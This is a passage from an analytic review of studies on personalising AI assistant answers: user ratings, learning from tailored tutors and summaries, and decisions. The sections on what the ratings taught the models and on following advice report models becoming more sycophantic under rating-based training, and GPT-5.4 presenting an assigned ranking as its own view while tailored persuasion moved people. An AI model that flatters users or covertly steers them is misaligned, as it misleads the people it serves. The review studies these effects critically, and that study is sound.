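Tailoring to written descriptions did worse than no tailoring, which matters because products such as ChatGPT mostly tailor this way. Outdated preferences probably weren't the cause, since nearly all participants still endorsed theirs. The content of the descriptions may have mattered more. Models that received only demographics averaged a rating of 52, while those that also received the fuller profile averaged 59. Judging by the differences in the table, the generic model must also have averaged about 59, so the fuller profile seems to have neither helped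 nor hurt. Kirk and colleagues, however, combine the two kinds of description in most of their analysis.

Length also explains a good part of these results. The first answers from models with a written description averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the written descriptions no longer had a significant disadvantage in choices or rankings, while the model with personal tokens kept a smaller lead over the generic one. The researchers also used small models and did not try to perfect the instructions. Kirk and colleagues expect written descriptions to work better in the strongest models, so their result is a reason for caution about the method more than evidence of how well it works in ChatGPT.

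### What the ratings taught the models

Kirk and colleagues had another AI model grade the answers on several traits, from 1 to 10. Besides writing more, the two trained models scored higher than the models with no extra training, by 0.46 points for specificity, 0.50 for sycophancy and 0.63 for relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend instead of a tool. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, each point of sycophancy with 2.25, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11.

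People presumably hope tailoring will make answers more specific, but sycophancy is harder to reconcile with what they said. Nearly half of PRISM participants had asked for truthfulness, yet participants from the same group gave higher ratings to answers with more flattery and unearned agreement. Those answers may harm people, so someone's ratings are not automatically a better guide to what they want than their own words. If the mortgage shopper tells an assistant not to flatter him and then rates the flattering answers higher, his instruction may be the better guide.

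The increase in sycophancy came from training on ratings in general, so it is not evidence against personal tailoring itself. But it does mean an assistant that learns from each person's approval could pick up habits that person would reject if asked.

Participants' preference for being asked over being profiled also shows in their views of individual methods. They found it most acceptable for an AI to learn from their written instructions or their ratings. They were least comfortable with personality profiles and with cameras that track facial expressions. They thought letting an assistant learn from their full chat history would help it but leave them with less control. Learning from ratings was also the most successful method in the experiment. Rating answers feels like being asked, even though people cannot see everything a model learns from their ratings.

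### Why people misjudge their own preferences

People may misdescribe their preferences because they misremember what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 people who handle email at work. Each person saw 15 pairs of invented work emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to answer, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

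Effort correlated most strongly with people's choices, at about 0.6, while urgency had no correlation. But when participants later ranked the four factors, urgency came first. Lai and colleagues call this "a complete preference inversion", which is too strong, because the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Participants ranked effort roughly correctly but placed urgency much too high.

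The comments suggest how this happened. When people explained a choice they had just made, they mentioned urgency about 20% of the time, but 66% mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that deadlines are easy to remember because they are stressful, and that wanting help to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking.

A rule that weighted the four factors by their stated importance predicted 57.7% of people's choices. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%, so asking people directly gave the rule no advantage. Weights based on behaviour reached 61.3%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers appear to have derived the weights from the same choices they predicted. The study also used only 16 emails, and wanting help with an email is different from wanting a certain kind of answer.

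People may also struggle to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions to an AI with examples of people's choices. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions did. Ellis and Huang attributed most of the difference between the methods to people's difficulty turning preferences into instructions. Participants also misjudged which method worked better and often chose the less accurate one.

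Even with fiction, where readers have had years to learn what they enjoy, survey answers predicted readers' choices less accurately than their past choices did. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best method based on survey answers reached about 63%, where guessing would get 50%.

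The 75.8% is probably too high, and so probably overstates the advantage of watching people's choices over asking them what they like. The researchers tested the model after each round of training and kept the round that scored best on the test pairs. With ten test pairs at a time, luck can raise the best score a lot. A simple statistical model and a written profile based on past choices, neither of which involved picking the best round, got about 62% and 61% from the same 90 choices. A language model that saw only the survey answers also got 61%. On those figures, the survey answers predicted about as well as the reader's past choices, and neither was very accurate.

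### Could more data help?

People differ in what they like, even though their stated preferences predict it only weakly. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, above all in how they respond to length. Measured against the spread of each person's own ratings, the average effect of length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven tends to rate shorter answers higher. An assistant that gives everybody the most popular length would not suit that minority.

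An assistant would still have to identify these people, and six conversations are too few for that. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the effect of length in each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated. The differences in length preference could still be real, because simulated data with real, stable differences of the same size produced a similarly weak relationship. But the evidence that people do differ depends on the assumptions of one statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that the differences were zero.

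The effect of length also varied about as much between one person's conversations as between different people. Someone might want two lines about a recipe and a full page about a medical result, so no single length setting would suit both.

Nobody knows how much history would be enough. In LiteraryTaste, predictions were still improving at 90 choices per reader. In PRISM, they did not clearly improve with each earlier conversation, but no participant had more than six, which an assistant used every day could collect in a week.

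Some small experiments have had better results with short histories. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that offers help unprompted and adjusts its timing and tone to the user's feedback. The 34 participants preferred the personalised version more often, and reported more satisfaction as it adapted over several sessions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each compared 15 pairs of answers so the system could learn their taste. They then picked answers tailored to them over ordinary ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

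That is a substantial preference after only 15 comparisons. But the volunteers might have liked many of the same changes, in which case one revised version could have pleased most of them without any tailoring. The comparison with ordinary GPT-4o can't rule this out. PRISM-X did include a model trained on what people liked in general, and most of the apparent benefit of personal training came from this general training.

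## Does tailoring improve comprehension and learning?

PRISM-X showed which answers people liked best, but not whether they understood more afterwards. Several teams have tested what people learned from explanations, summaries or lessons that a language model had tailored to them. Most of these teams tailored the material to people's mistakes, questions, interests or reading habits, and few tailored it to their preferences.

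### Learning styles with an AI tutor

*Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load* (Karerwa, Rolon-Merette and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the classroom experiments on learning styles. Forty people completed a questionnaire based on the Felder–Silverman scheme, which classifies learners by, for example, whether they prefer pictures or words. Their answers placed each of them in one of two categories, and the personalised AI tutor was instructed to adjust its tone, manner and explanations to suit that category. Participants studied three mathematics topics with personalised or non-personalised tutoring and took a short quiz after each. Quiz accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tutoring.

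With 40 people, that result rules out very little. If half of them had the personalised tutor, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.64 standard deviations, so matching could be helping or harming by that much even if both groups had scored the same. In the 2024 meta-analysis of learning styles, the average gain from matching was 0.31, which an experiment with two groups of 20 would detect only about one time in six. If each person instead had both kinds of tutoring, the margin might shrink to about 0.32, which still wouldn't rule out a gain of 0.31. The experiment would usually have detected a gain of a full standard deviation, but few people expect one that large. The experiment also doesn't show whether each category of learner did best with its own style, as the crossover test requires.

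Participants' pupils dilated less with the personalised tutor. Pupils widen when people think hard, so Karerwa and colleagues interpret this as lower mental load. The matched explanations may have been easier to follow, leaving more attention for the mathematics. Alternatively, participants may have made less effort, although trends in three behavioural measures suggested more active engagement. Lower load does not necessarily mean more learning, since an undemanding lesson can also reduce load. Karerwa and colleagues suggest that future studies follow learners for longer to see whether the lower load leads to better results.

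A null result is also hard to interpret if the matched lessons barely differed. While preparing an experiment on students, Weijers, Fidelis de Castilho and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Quantifying learning-style adaptation in effectiveness of LLM teaching*. They wrote instructions for four learning styles and had GPT-4 answer the same question 25 times under each. When they compared the answers by meaning, the answers did not form separate groups by style. GPT-4, given the 100 answers without labels, assigned 79 to a single style, learning by applying.

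GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models probably follow such instructions more closely. But Weijers and colleagues also found a problem that a better model might not fix. When they told GPT-4 to act as a teaching assistant, it became so encouraging that it often failed to correct students' wrong answers, so a request about manner also changed the substance of the teaching. GPT-4 corrected wrong answers more consistently once they told it to solve each problem itself before replying.

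### Explaining people's own mistakes

An assistant could respond to the mistake a person has just made instead of to their learning style. This tailors the explanation to a need rather than a preference, and it sounds more promising. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this approach on 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem.

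Everyone practised on three more problems. One asked for an equation describing a rectangular yard that uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate in one side. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 people to each of four kinds of feedback:

- **Correct answer.** People saw whether they were right, and the correct equation.
- **Generic explanation.** They also saw a diagram and a written explanation, the same for everybody.
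- **Personalised explanation.** People who made a mistake got the generic explanation plus two or three sentences about their own error, which Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote on the spot.
- **Guided correction.** Gemini withheld the answer and asked questions to help people find it themselves. If they had not found it after six replies, it told them.

The personal notes made no detectable difference to any of the test scores. People who got them rated the feedback slightly more helpful than people who got only the generic explanation did, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance.

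This is a better test than one with 40 people, but it could still have missed a modest benefit, because with 100 people in each group the margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations. Each person probably saw only about two notes, judging by how many mistakes people made in the guided group. The notes also supplemented a full explanation, so they may have had little to add. The experiment gives no reason to expect much from adding a personal note to a good general explanation, but it didn't test replacing a poor explanation with a personal note.

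The three groups that got some explanation, including the guided group, rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations more helpful than the group that saw only correct answers did, and felt 0.33 standard deviations better prepared for the test. But explanations did not reliably raise their test scores. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn as much by comparing their own equation with the right one as by reading why it is right.

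Guided correction helped, although the researchers had predicted it would not. On the three test questions most like the practice problems, the guided group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two groups that read explanations. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the guided group had no advantage on the other two questions. The guided group also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, and felt better prepared, so satisfaction rose along with learning.

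The guided questions were tailored too, since each one depended on the person's last answer. One participant left out a side of the yard because it had a gate, and the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side. But the guided group also got more practice and spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 in the other groups. A tutor that asked everyone the same questions might have worked as well. Asher and colleagues credit the practice, arguing that people learn by making mistakes and fixing them. People in the guided group who fixed more of their mistakes did score higher, though they may have been quicker learners to begin with.

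Trials of access to an AI tutor, such as a two-year trial of Khan Academy's Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, compare having the tutor with not having it, so they do not test tailoring.

### Do different people need different feedback?

Tailoring feedback is only worthwhile if the best feedback differs from person to person. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers gave 321 Japanese students, aged about 15 and 16, seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. GPT-5 had written six versions of the feedback for every possible answer. The plain version explained what was right or wrong without revealing the answer. The others highlighted key terms, added steps and a checklist, introduced more advanced material, covered every part of the reasoning, or added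 praise. For each question, the researchers chose the version at random rather than matching it to the student.

After a wrong answer, 64.2% of students who read the plain feedback got the question right on their next try, compared with 46.9% of those who read the least effective version. Students did significantly worse with the versions that had praise, advanced material or a checklist than with the plain one. Yet they rated the checklist version among the top three on four of the six qualities they judged. The checklist seems to have looked useful without helping them much with the question. These results concern the next attempt at the same question, which favours direct feedback. Richer feedback might help more with lasting understanding, which nobody tested.

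The researchers also used a personality questionnaire to sort students into social, reserved and adaptable groups, which rated the feedback somewhat differently. Reserved students, for instance, gave relatively low marks for clarity to the versions with praise and advanced material, while social students trusted all six versions about equally. But the plain version and the one with highlighted terms did fairly well in every group. Furuhashi and colleagues warn against treating the differences as fixed preferences. Their analysis by personality covers only ratings, so it doesn't show whether the same feedback also worked best for all three groups.

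### Examples from people's own lives

Many AI lessons tailor their examples instead of their style. A student who loves K-pop, for instance, might learn about psychological rewards through concert tickets. Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues (2024), in *PAIGE*, used exactly this example in one of their podcasts. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro turn textbook chapters into conversations between a host and a guest, each about 11 minutes long. Some podcasts were the same for everyone in content, while others drew on the listener's major, age group, interests and preferred learning style. The researchers assigned 180 American college students to a personalised podcast, a generic podcast or the textbook chapter, in one of three subjects. Everyone then took a ten-question test. These are the average scores, with 20 students behind each number:

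| Subject | Personalised podcast | Generic podcast | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 7.30 | 5.85 | 5.95 |
| Psychology | 5.70 | 4.75 | 4.80 |
| American government | 6.70 | 6.10 | 7.15 |

Do and colleagues conclude that personalisation helped in some subjects but not others, reporting a significant gain in philosophy, a trend in psychology and no significant difference between formats in government. The evidence that the subject mattered is weaker than they report, because their test statistic for the difference between subjects corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the printed value of below 0.01.

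The evidence for an overall gain is correspondingly stronger. Students scored higher with personalised podcasts than with generic ones in all three subjects. The average advantage was one question in ten, with a margin of error of about half a question, which is a substantial gain for such a short lesson. Students were no more satisfied with the personalised podcasts, rating both kinds 5.25 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 4.52 for the textbook. These ratings did not correlate with test scores. Students liked the generic podcasts better than the textbook but did not learn more from them.

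This result can't be credited to preferred learning style, since the podcasts also used three other facts about each student. It also doesn't show that the examples had to be personal. A story about getting concert tickets may be more vivid than a remark about food and water, even to someone who dislikes K-pop. Giving some students a podcast tailored to somebody else could have tested this. Several students in the government group found the personal references irrelevant or distracting.

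Other experiments with personal examples add less evidence. Lim, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025) built PAGE, which adds analogies to university lessons based on a student's major and interests. A pianist, for example, might read that practice strengthens connections in a neural network much as it does in the brain. They randomly assigned 40 students to the personalised or the standard version and report better "learning outcomes" with the personalised one.

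Lim and colleagues' questionnaire uses that heading for two self-ratings as well as for a 15-minute test designed by an instructor. They write that the personalised group scored higher on the test, but in the text they report neither the average scores nor a significance test. The student-by-student figures they publish are all self-ratings. For example, students in the personalised group rated the clarity of the explanations 4.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.55 in the standard group. These ratings show that students liked the personalised lessons, but they are little help in judging how much more the students learned.

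Google's Learn Your Way rewrites a textbook chapter for the student's grade and interests. It also adds quizzes with feedback and offers the material as slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson or a mind map. *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 high-school students, who were given a chapter on the adolescent brain either in Learn Your Way or as an ordinary PDF. Students with Learn Your Way averaged 9.2 out of 12 on an immediate test, against 8.2 for those with the PDF. On a shorter test three to seven days later, they averaged 4.7 out of 6, against 4.0. They also enjoyed their tool more and were more willing to use it again.

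A delayed test is rare in this research, and it makes the result more useful. But the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. With the more usual two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss significance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. All 30 students in the Learn Your Way group took its quizzes, and quizzes help people remember material regardless of their interests. These students also studied for almost nine minutes longer on average. Heldreth and colleagues found no clear link between study time and scores, but groups of 30 are too small to rule one out.

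Learn Your Way also let students choose their format, which is a revealed preference. Eighteen of the 30 tried at least one format besides the main text. They scored 9.6, compared with 8.6 for the other 12, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Since students decided whether to explore, the more motivated ones may have tried more formats.

Heldreth and colleagues describe an experiment by Leong and colleagues in which a vocabulary app put new words into personalised sentences or stories. This made students more motivated but did not improve their performance. With the podcasts, by contrast, students learned more but did not like them more. Personal examples can evidently affect enjoyment and learning separately, so enjoyment ratings are a poor substitute for tests of learning.

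### Answering people's own questions

People reading about their health often have questions that a standard leaflet doesn't answer. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary based on the reader's questions is easier to understand. Fifty people without medical training each read six summaries of medical research. Three were plain-language summaries by experts from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For the other three, participants asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a new summary based on the conversation.

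Participants scored an average of 9.83 on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones, a gain of 0.80 with a margin of error of about 0.6. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and the rest scored the same. Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities measured, including simplicity and fit to their needs. But people who gave higher ratings did not understand more.

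The personalised summaries differed from the expert ones in several ways besides personalisation. A model wrote them instead of a person, their length and style were different, and participants discussed the research with a chatbot before reading them. That discussion alone might account for the gain. Everyone also read the expert summaries first, so they had more practice with the questions when they reached the personalised ones. Chan and colleagues point out that scores jumped when the personalised summaries began instead of rising gradually, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A fairer comparison would let everyone chat first, then give half of them a summary based on someone else's questions.

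Tailoring may also make summaries less accurate. In separate automated tests, Chan and colleagues had several models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader, then used GPT-5.2 to check the explanations that the models had added to the original research. In GPT-5.2's own summaries, the check confirmed 64% of these explanations without a profile, but only 51% with a structured profile. An unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily false, because the check used only five short extracts from the medical literature. Still, a reader who asks for simpler explanations may get more unverified claims. A comprehension test based only on the summary would not catch this, since a person can understand a mistaken explanation.

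### The same sentences in a different order

The strongest result in favour of tailoring comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026). Munduku and Negre kept the wording of a six-sentence explanation fixed and changed only the order of the sentences, based on how each reader had interpreted information before.

First, 122 people wrote what they thought of four everyday offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service. Each offer came with six kinds of information, including the price, how to get access and the conditions of use. Software estimated which kinds each person wrote about most prominently and which they tended to mention together. It then used these estimates to order the sentences in explanations of four new recommendations, including a film and a cooking workshop. The most prominent kind usually came first, and the two kinds the person most often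 mentioned together appeared side by side.

Each participant read one recommendation in each of four orders, without knowing which was which. The explanation then disappeared, and the participant answered two multiple-choice questions about it. These are the results:

| How the sentences were ordered | Correct answers | Strongly felt they understood |
|---|---|---|
| By the reader's own habits | 86.5% | 63.1% |
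| By another participant's habits | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| By everybody else's average habits | 63.9% | 34.4% |
| By a language model that knew the reader's habits | 73.0% | 44.3% |

The last column shows the percentage of people who chose "agree", the highest of three options. People spent about 40 seconds on the explanation regardless of its order, so extra reading time doesn't explain the difference. They were no more likely to accept the recommendation when the order suited them, which suggests that the explanations became clearer but not more persuasive.

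This experiment isolates the effect of matching better than the others do, because it compared an order based on the reader's own habits with one based on another participant's. Both orders came from the same procedure and contained the same sentences, so the advantage must come from the fit between the order and the reader.

It still doesn't measure the value of matching, which depends on how well people would do with the best single order for everybody. The average order probably wasn't the best one, since people did no better with it than with a stranger's order. Six sentences can be arranged in 720 ways, and an order chosen for how well most readers understood it might have closed some of the gap.

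Reordering a few short sentences raised the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points, a surprisingly large effect. Everyone got the same questions, so the software couldn't have been placing each reader's tested facts first. Munduku and Negre do not claim to know why the order mattered. The answers may partly reflect short-term memory, and each person answered only two questions per order. For one of the four recommendations, the language model's order also did slightly better than the reader's own. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone builds a product on it.

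Even if the result holds up, it concerns how people interpret information, not what they say they want. Munduku and Negre did not include a group whose sentences followed their stated preferences. An earlier experiment by the same team did order explanations by how important people said each piece of information was to them, and the effects depended on how long people had to read. But the team seems to have mainly measured whether people accepted the recommendation, not whether they understood it.

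These experiments don't answer the question for the mortgage shopper. None of the teams took written requests such as "be brief and use diagrams", followed them for only some people, and then tested everyone's understanding. The learning-style experiment came closest, but it used a questionnaire instead of written requests and was too small to settle much. The table shows what each experiment did.

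| Study | What it fitted the material to | Comparison | Satisfaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karerwa and colleagues | Learning-style category from a questionnaire | Non-personalised tutor | – | No significant difference in quiz accuracy |
| Asher and colleagues, personal notes | The learner's mistake | Generic explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Asher and colleagues, guided correction | The learner's latest answer, with extra practice | Generic and personalised explanations | Higher | Higher by 0.24 standard deviations on practised skills only |
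| Furuhashi and colleagues | Nothing about the learner | Six kinds of feedback | Plain feedback and checklists both rated well | Plain feedback best on the next try, checklists worse |
| Do and colleagues | Major, age group, interests and preferred learning style | Generic podcast | No difference | Higher by about one question in ten |
| Lim and colleagues | Major and interests | Standard lesson | Higher | Reported as higher, without scores in the text |
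| Heldreth and colleagues | Grade and interests, with quizzes and a choice of formats | PDF textbook | Higher | Higher at once and after 3–7 days, on one-sided tests |
| Chan and colleagues | The reader's questions | Expert summary, always read first | Higher, but unrelated to comprehension | 9.83 against 9.03 |
| Munduku and Negre | Habits in the reader's past interpretations | Another person's order | More people felt they understood | 86.5% correct against 66.0% |

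## Does tailoring improve decisions?

The mortgage shopper could pass a test on fixed and variable rates and still choose the wrong loan, perhaps because a low first-year payment appealed to him. To find out whether tailoring improves decisions, researchers have to look at what people choose, and they need a standard for judging which choices are better.

### What makes a decision good

Some decisions have a right answer, such as which loan will cost the shopper least. In experiments on such decisions, people typically give an answer, see an AI's advice and then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and reviews how researchers measure both. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates a rate for each, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The over-reliance rate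 is how often people switch when the AI is wrong, and the under-reliance rate is how often they don't switch when it is right.

Other decisions, such as which film to watch tonight, are matters of taste, and the only standard is the person's own judgement afterwards. That judgement is subjective but still counts as an outcome, as do answers to the WHO-5 well-being questionnaire.

Bilgic and Mooney turned this idea into a measure in 2005, in a study of book recommendations. It has three steps:

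1. A person reads an explanation of an item and rates how much they expect to like it.
2. They try the item, or learn more about it.
3. They rate it again.

The smaller the gap between the rating someone expects to give a film and the rating they give after watching it, the better informed the first rating was. Someone who expects a 6 out of 7 and gives a 3 has a gap of three points, as does someone who expects a 3 and gives a 6. These two errors would cancel out if researchers subtracted one rating from the other and averaged the results, so it is safer to average the sizes of the gaps. An explanation that persuades everyone to watch everything will rightly do badly on this measure.

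### Cameras and films

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) used this measure in four experiments. They expected personalised explanations to help people judge items more accurately.

In the camera experiment, 47 people first rated how important they found six features: brand, price, type, zoom, resolution and weight. Each person then rated four cameras based on very short descriptions. One group read about the three features each person had rated most important. A second group always read about type, brand and price, which had ranked highest in a small survey of university staff and photography club members. A third group saw only a bar chart of other buyers' ratings. After rating each camera, participants read reviews of it on Amazon and rated it again.

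People rated the personal descriptions 3.27 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.38 for the standard ones. But their first ratings of the cameras were less accurate with the personal descriptions, off by an average of 1.88 points compared with 1.14. Both differences were statistically significant.

Tintarev and Masthoff ran two similar experiments with films, in which people named their favourite actors, directors and genres and also read Amazon reviews in place of watching anything. In the fourth experiment, people watched up to three short films, such as *The Wrong Trousers* and *Mr. Bean's Christmas*. These are the averages for the two kinds of description, with the number of people in each experiment including the third group:

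| Experiment | People | Liking, standard | Liking, personal | Gap, standard | Gap, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, with reviews | 46 | 2.50 | 3.09 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Films, with reviews (revised) | 33 | 2.72 | 3.31 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras, with reviews | 47 | 2.38 | 3.27 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films, watched | 48 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

In the first two film experiments, the gaps were again larger with personal descriptions, but not significantly. People liked the personal descriptions more in both experiments, though the difference was significant only in the first. Their comments suggest that they felt entitled to the information they had asked for. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008), an earlier report on the first experiment, quotes a participant who wrote that "a loss of trust happened here" when the description didn't mention that Stanley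 Kubrick, a favourite director, had made the film.

Information that people call important could make their judgements worse because they may not know which information they need. For films, Tintarev and Masthoff point out that a favourite actor is a poor guide, since actors give good and bad performances and sometimes have only a minor role. They had expected cameras to be different, because a camera's features are more objective. But the cameras cost between £106 and £1,695, and price may have been a better guide to quality than zoom or weight, whatever people had asked to hear about. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the email study by Lai and colleagues, whose participants also misjudged what mattered to them.

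Part of the difference may come from how it was measured. Participants could decline to rate a camera, and 16.7% of first ratings were missing with the standard descriptions, compared with 1.6% with the personal ones. The averages leave out those cases, which makes the standard descriptions look better. If everyone who declined had instead chosen the middle of the scale and been wrong by three points, the most possible from there, the average gaps would be roughly 1.45 and 1.90, so the personal descriptions would still do worse. The gaps would be about equal only if every missing rating had been wrong by six points, the most the scale allows.

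Cautious ratings also have an advantage on this measure. Someone who answers 4 out of 7 can miss by at most three points, whereas someone who reads that a film stars their favourite actor may answer 7 and miss by six. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personal descriptions may have done badly partly because they gave people stronger opinions. This is a reason to doubt the measure, but also to worry about personalisation, since strong opinions based on weak evidence lead to bad purchases.

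The reliance on Amazon reviews is a more serious problem, because about 88% of the reviews of these cameras were positive and no participant used a camera. People who read personal descriptions changed their minds more after reading reviews, but this doesn't show that they would have been less happy with the camera they bought.

The harm disappeared when people watched the films themselves. The gap was about the same with personal descriptions (1.69) as with standard ones (1.78). People didn't prefer the personal descriptions this time either, apparently because short films have few famous names. The descriptions of cartoons listed the voice actors, who meant less to people than a character like Bugs Bunny would have.

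The third group, which was told only whether a film was among the Internet Movie Database's top 50 short films, had the smallest average gap in that experiment, 1.09. But 28.9% of that group's first ratings were missing, compared with 7.0% and 11.4% in the other groups. Counting each missing rating as a gap of three points would raise the average to about 1.6 for the third group and to between 1.8 and 1.9 for the others, which would remove most of the third group's advantage.

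None of Tintarev and Masthoff's four experiments found that describing the features people asked about helped them judge better, even when they liked those descriptions more. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation clearly harmed people's judgements in most cases. This is too strong, because only the camera experiment found significant harm compared with standard descriptions, with only about 16 people in each group. The experiments are unusually close to the mortgage shopper's case because the descriptions followed what people had said they wanted to know.

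### Following advice more

An AI assistant often recommends something, whereas a description of a camera leaves the decision to the buyer. Tailoring a recommendation could make people more likely to follow it, make them more confident or help them decide better. These effects are easy to confuse, because a person who has followed advice and feels confident about it looks much like a person who has made a good decision.

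Suppose that the mortgage shopper and an adviser disagree about which of two loans is cheaper, so that exactly one of them is right. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of such disagreements, and the shopper switches in a share *s* of them regardless of who is right, then

chance that he ends up right = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Suppose the adviser is right 60% of the time, and tailoring makes the shopper switch 50% of the time instead of 30%. His chance of ending up right rises from 46% to 50%. If the adviser is right only 40% of the time, the same tailoring lowers his chance from 54% to 50%. In general, his chance of being right changes by the increase in switching multiplied by (2a − 1), where a is the adviser's chance of being right. Persuasive tailoring therefore helps when the adviser is right more than half the time and hurts when the adviser is right less often. To help in both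 cases, tailoring would have to make people better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations often fail to do this even without tailoring. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured how much tailoring increases persuasion. The researchers asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. They had chosen companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking that it presented as its own judgement, but the researchers had assigned that ranking by rotating through all six possible orders.

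They varied two kinds of tailoring separately. For half the participants, GPT-5.4 adjusted its style to their personality, as measured by a questionnaire. For example, it might use exclamation marks and emoji with an extravert. For half of this group and half of the remaining participants, it connected its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, age, income or wish for security. The facts about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

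Tailoring to circumstances raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved people further towards the ranking that GPT-5.4 was defending. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the advice as more correct, trust GPT-5.4 more or like it better. A company that measured only satisfaction would therefore have missed the effect.

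These people followed the advice more, but there is no reason to think they decided better, because the ranking they moved towards was arbitrary. They didn't necessarily decide worse either, since all six rankings were defensible. With a less balanced set of companies, though, the same persuasion could have led them to a bad ranking.

Matching the style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings or their opinions of GPT-5.4, although they noticed that it sounded more like them. The style instructions were subtler than the references to participants' lives, and Rahman and colleagues warn against concluding that style never matters. They also based the style on a personality test rather than on anything participants had asked for.

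No money was at stake, and people may be harder to persuade when it is. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another person. They preferred ChatGPT's advice, but neither kind changed how much people gave. The advice wasn't tailored, so the experiment doesn't show whether referring to people's own lives would have made a difference.

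Tailoring can also make people less willing to take advice, at least at first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had no information about some of them, a record of earlier conversations with others, and a profile of the rest based on a long survey. After the first day, both tailored groups reported taking less of its advice than the untailored group did, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations.

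Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are put off by an AI that seems to know too much too soon. But the AI with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have changed its manner in some other way. People in all three groups took up more advice as the days passed, and the group with survey profiles largely caught up. A first conversation is therefore a poor guide to how people will treat an assistant they use every day. Still, Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

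At the end of the five days, participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household object, believing that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. The AI suggested some impossible uses, and people in the tailored groups accepted no more of these than those in the untailored group. People whose AI had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, which could mean they had become better at using good advice. But this was one of many additional comparisons that the researchers didn't correct for chance findings. The task also had nothing to do with relationships, and nobody scored the advice people took in their own lives. The groups did not differ in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided during the study.

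### Feeling surer

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people became more confident in their rankings after talking to GPT-5.4, by about 7 points out of 100 on average, even though it was defending an arbitrary order. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't reliably show that a decision improved. Some of the increase may be justified, since discussing a decision can clarify it even when the other side is wrong. Tailoring the style or content of the responses made no detectable difference to the increase.

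Self-described beginner and intermediate investors gained 8.8 points in confidence, compared with 4.0 for self-described advanced and expert investors. The less experienced group also felt more influenced. A first-time buyer asking about mortgages is closer to that group, so they may leave a conversation reassured without knowing whether the advice was good.

### Advisers who know the client's goals

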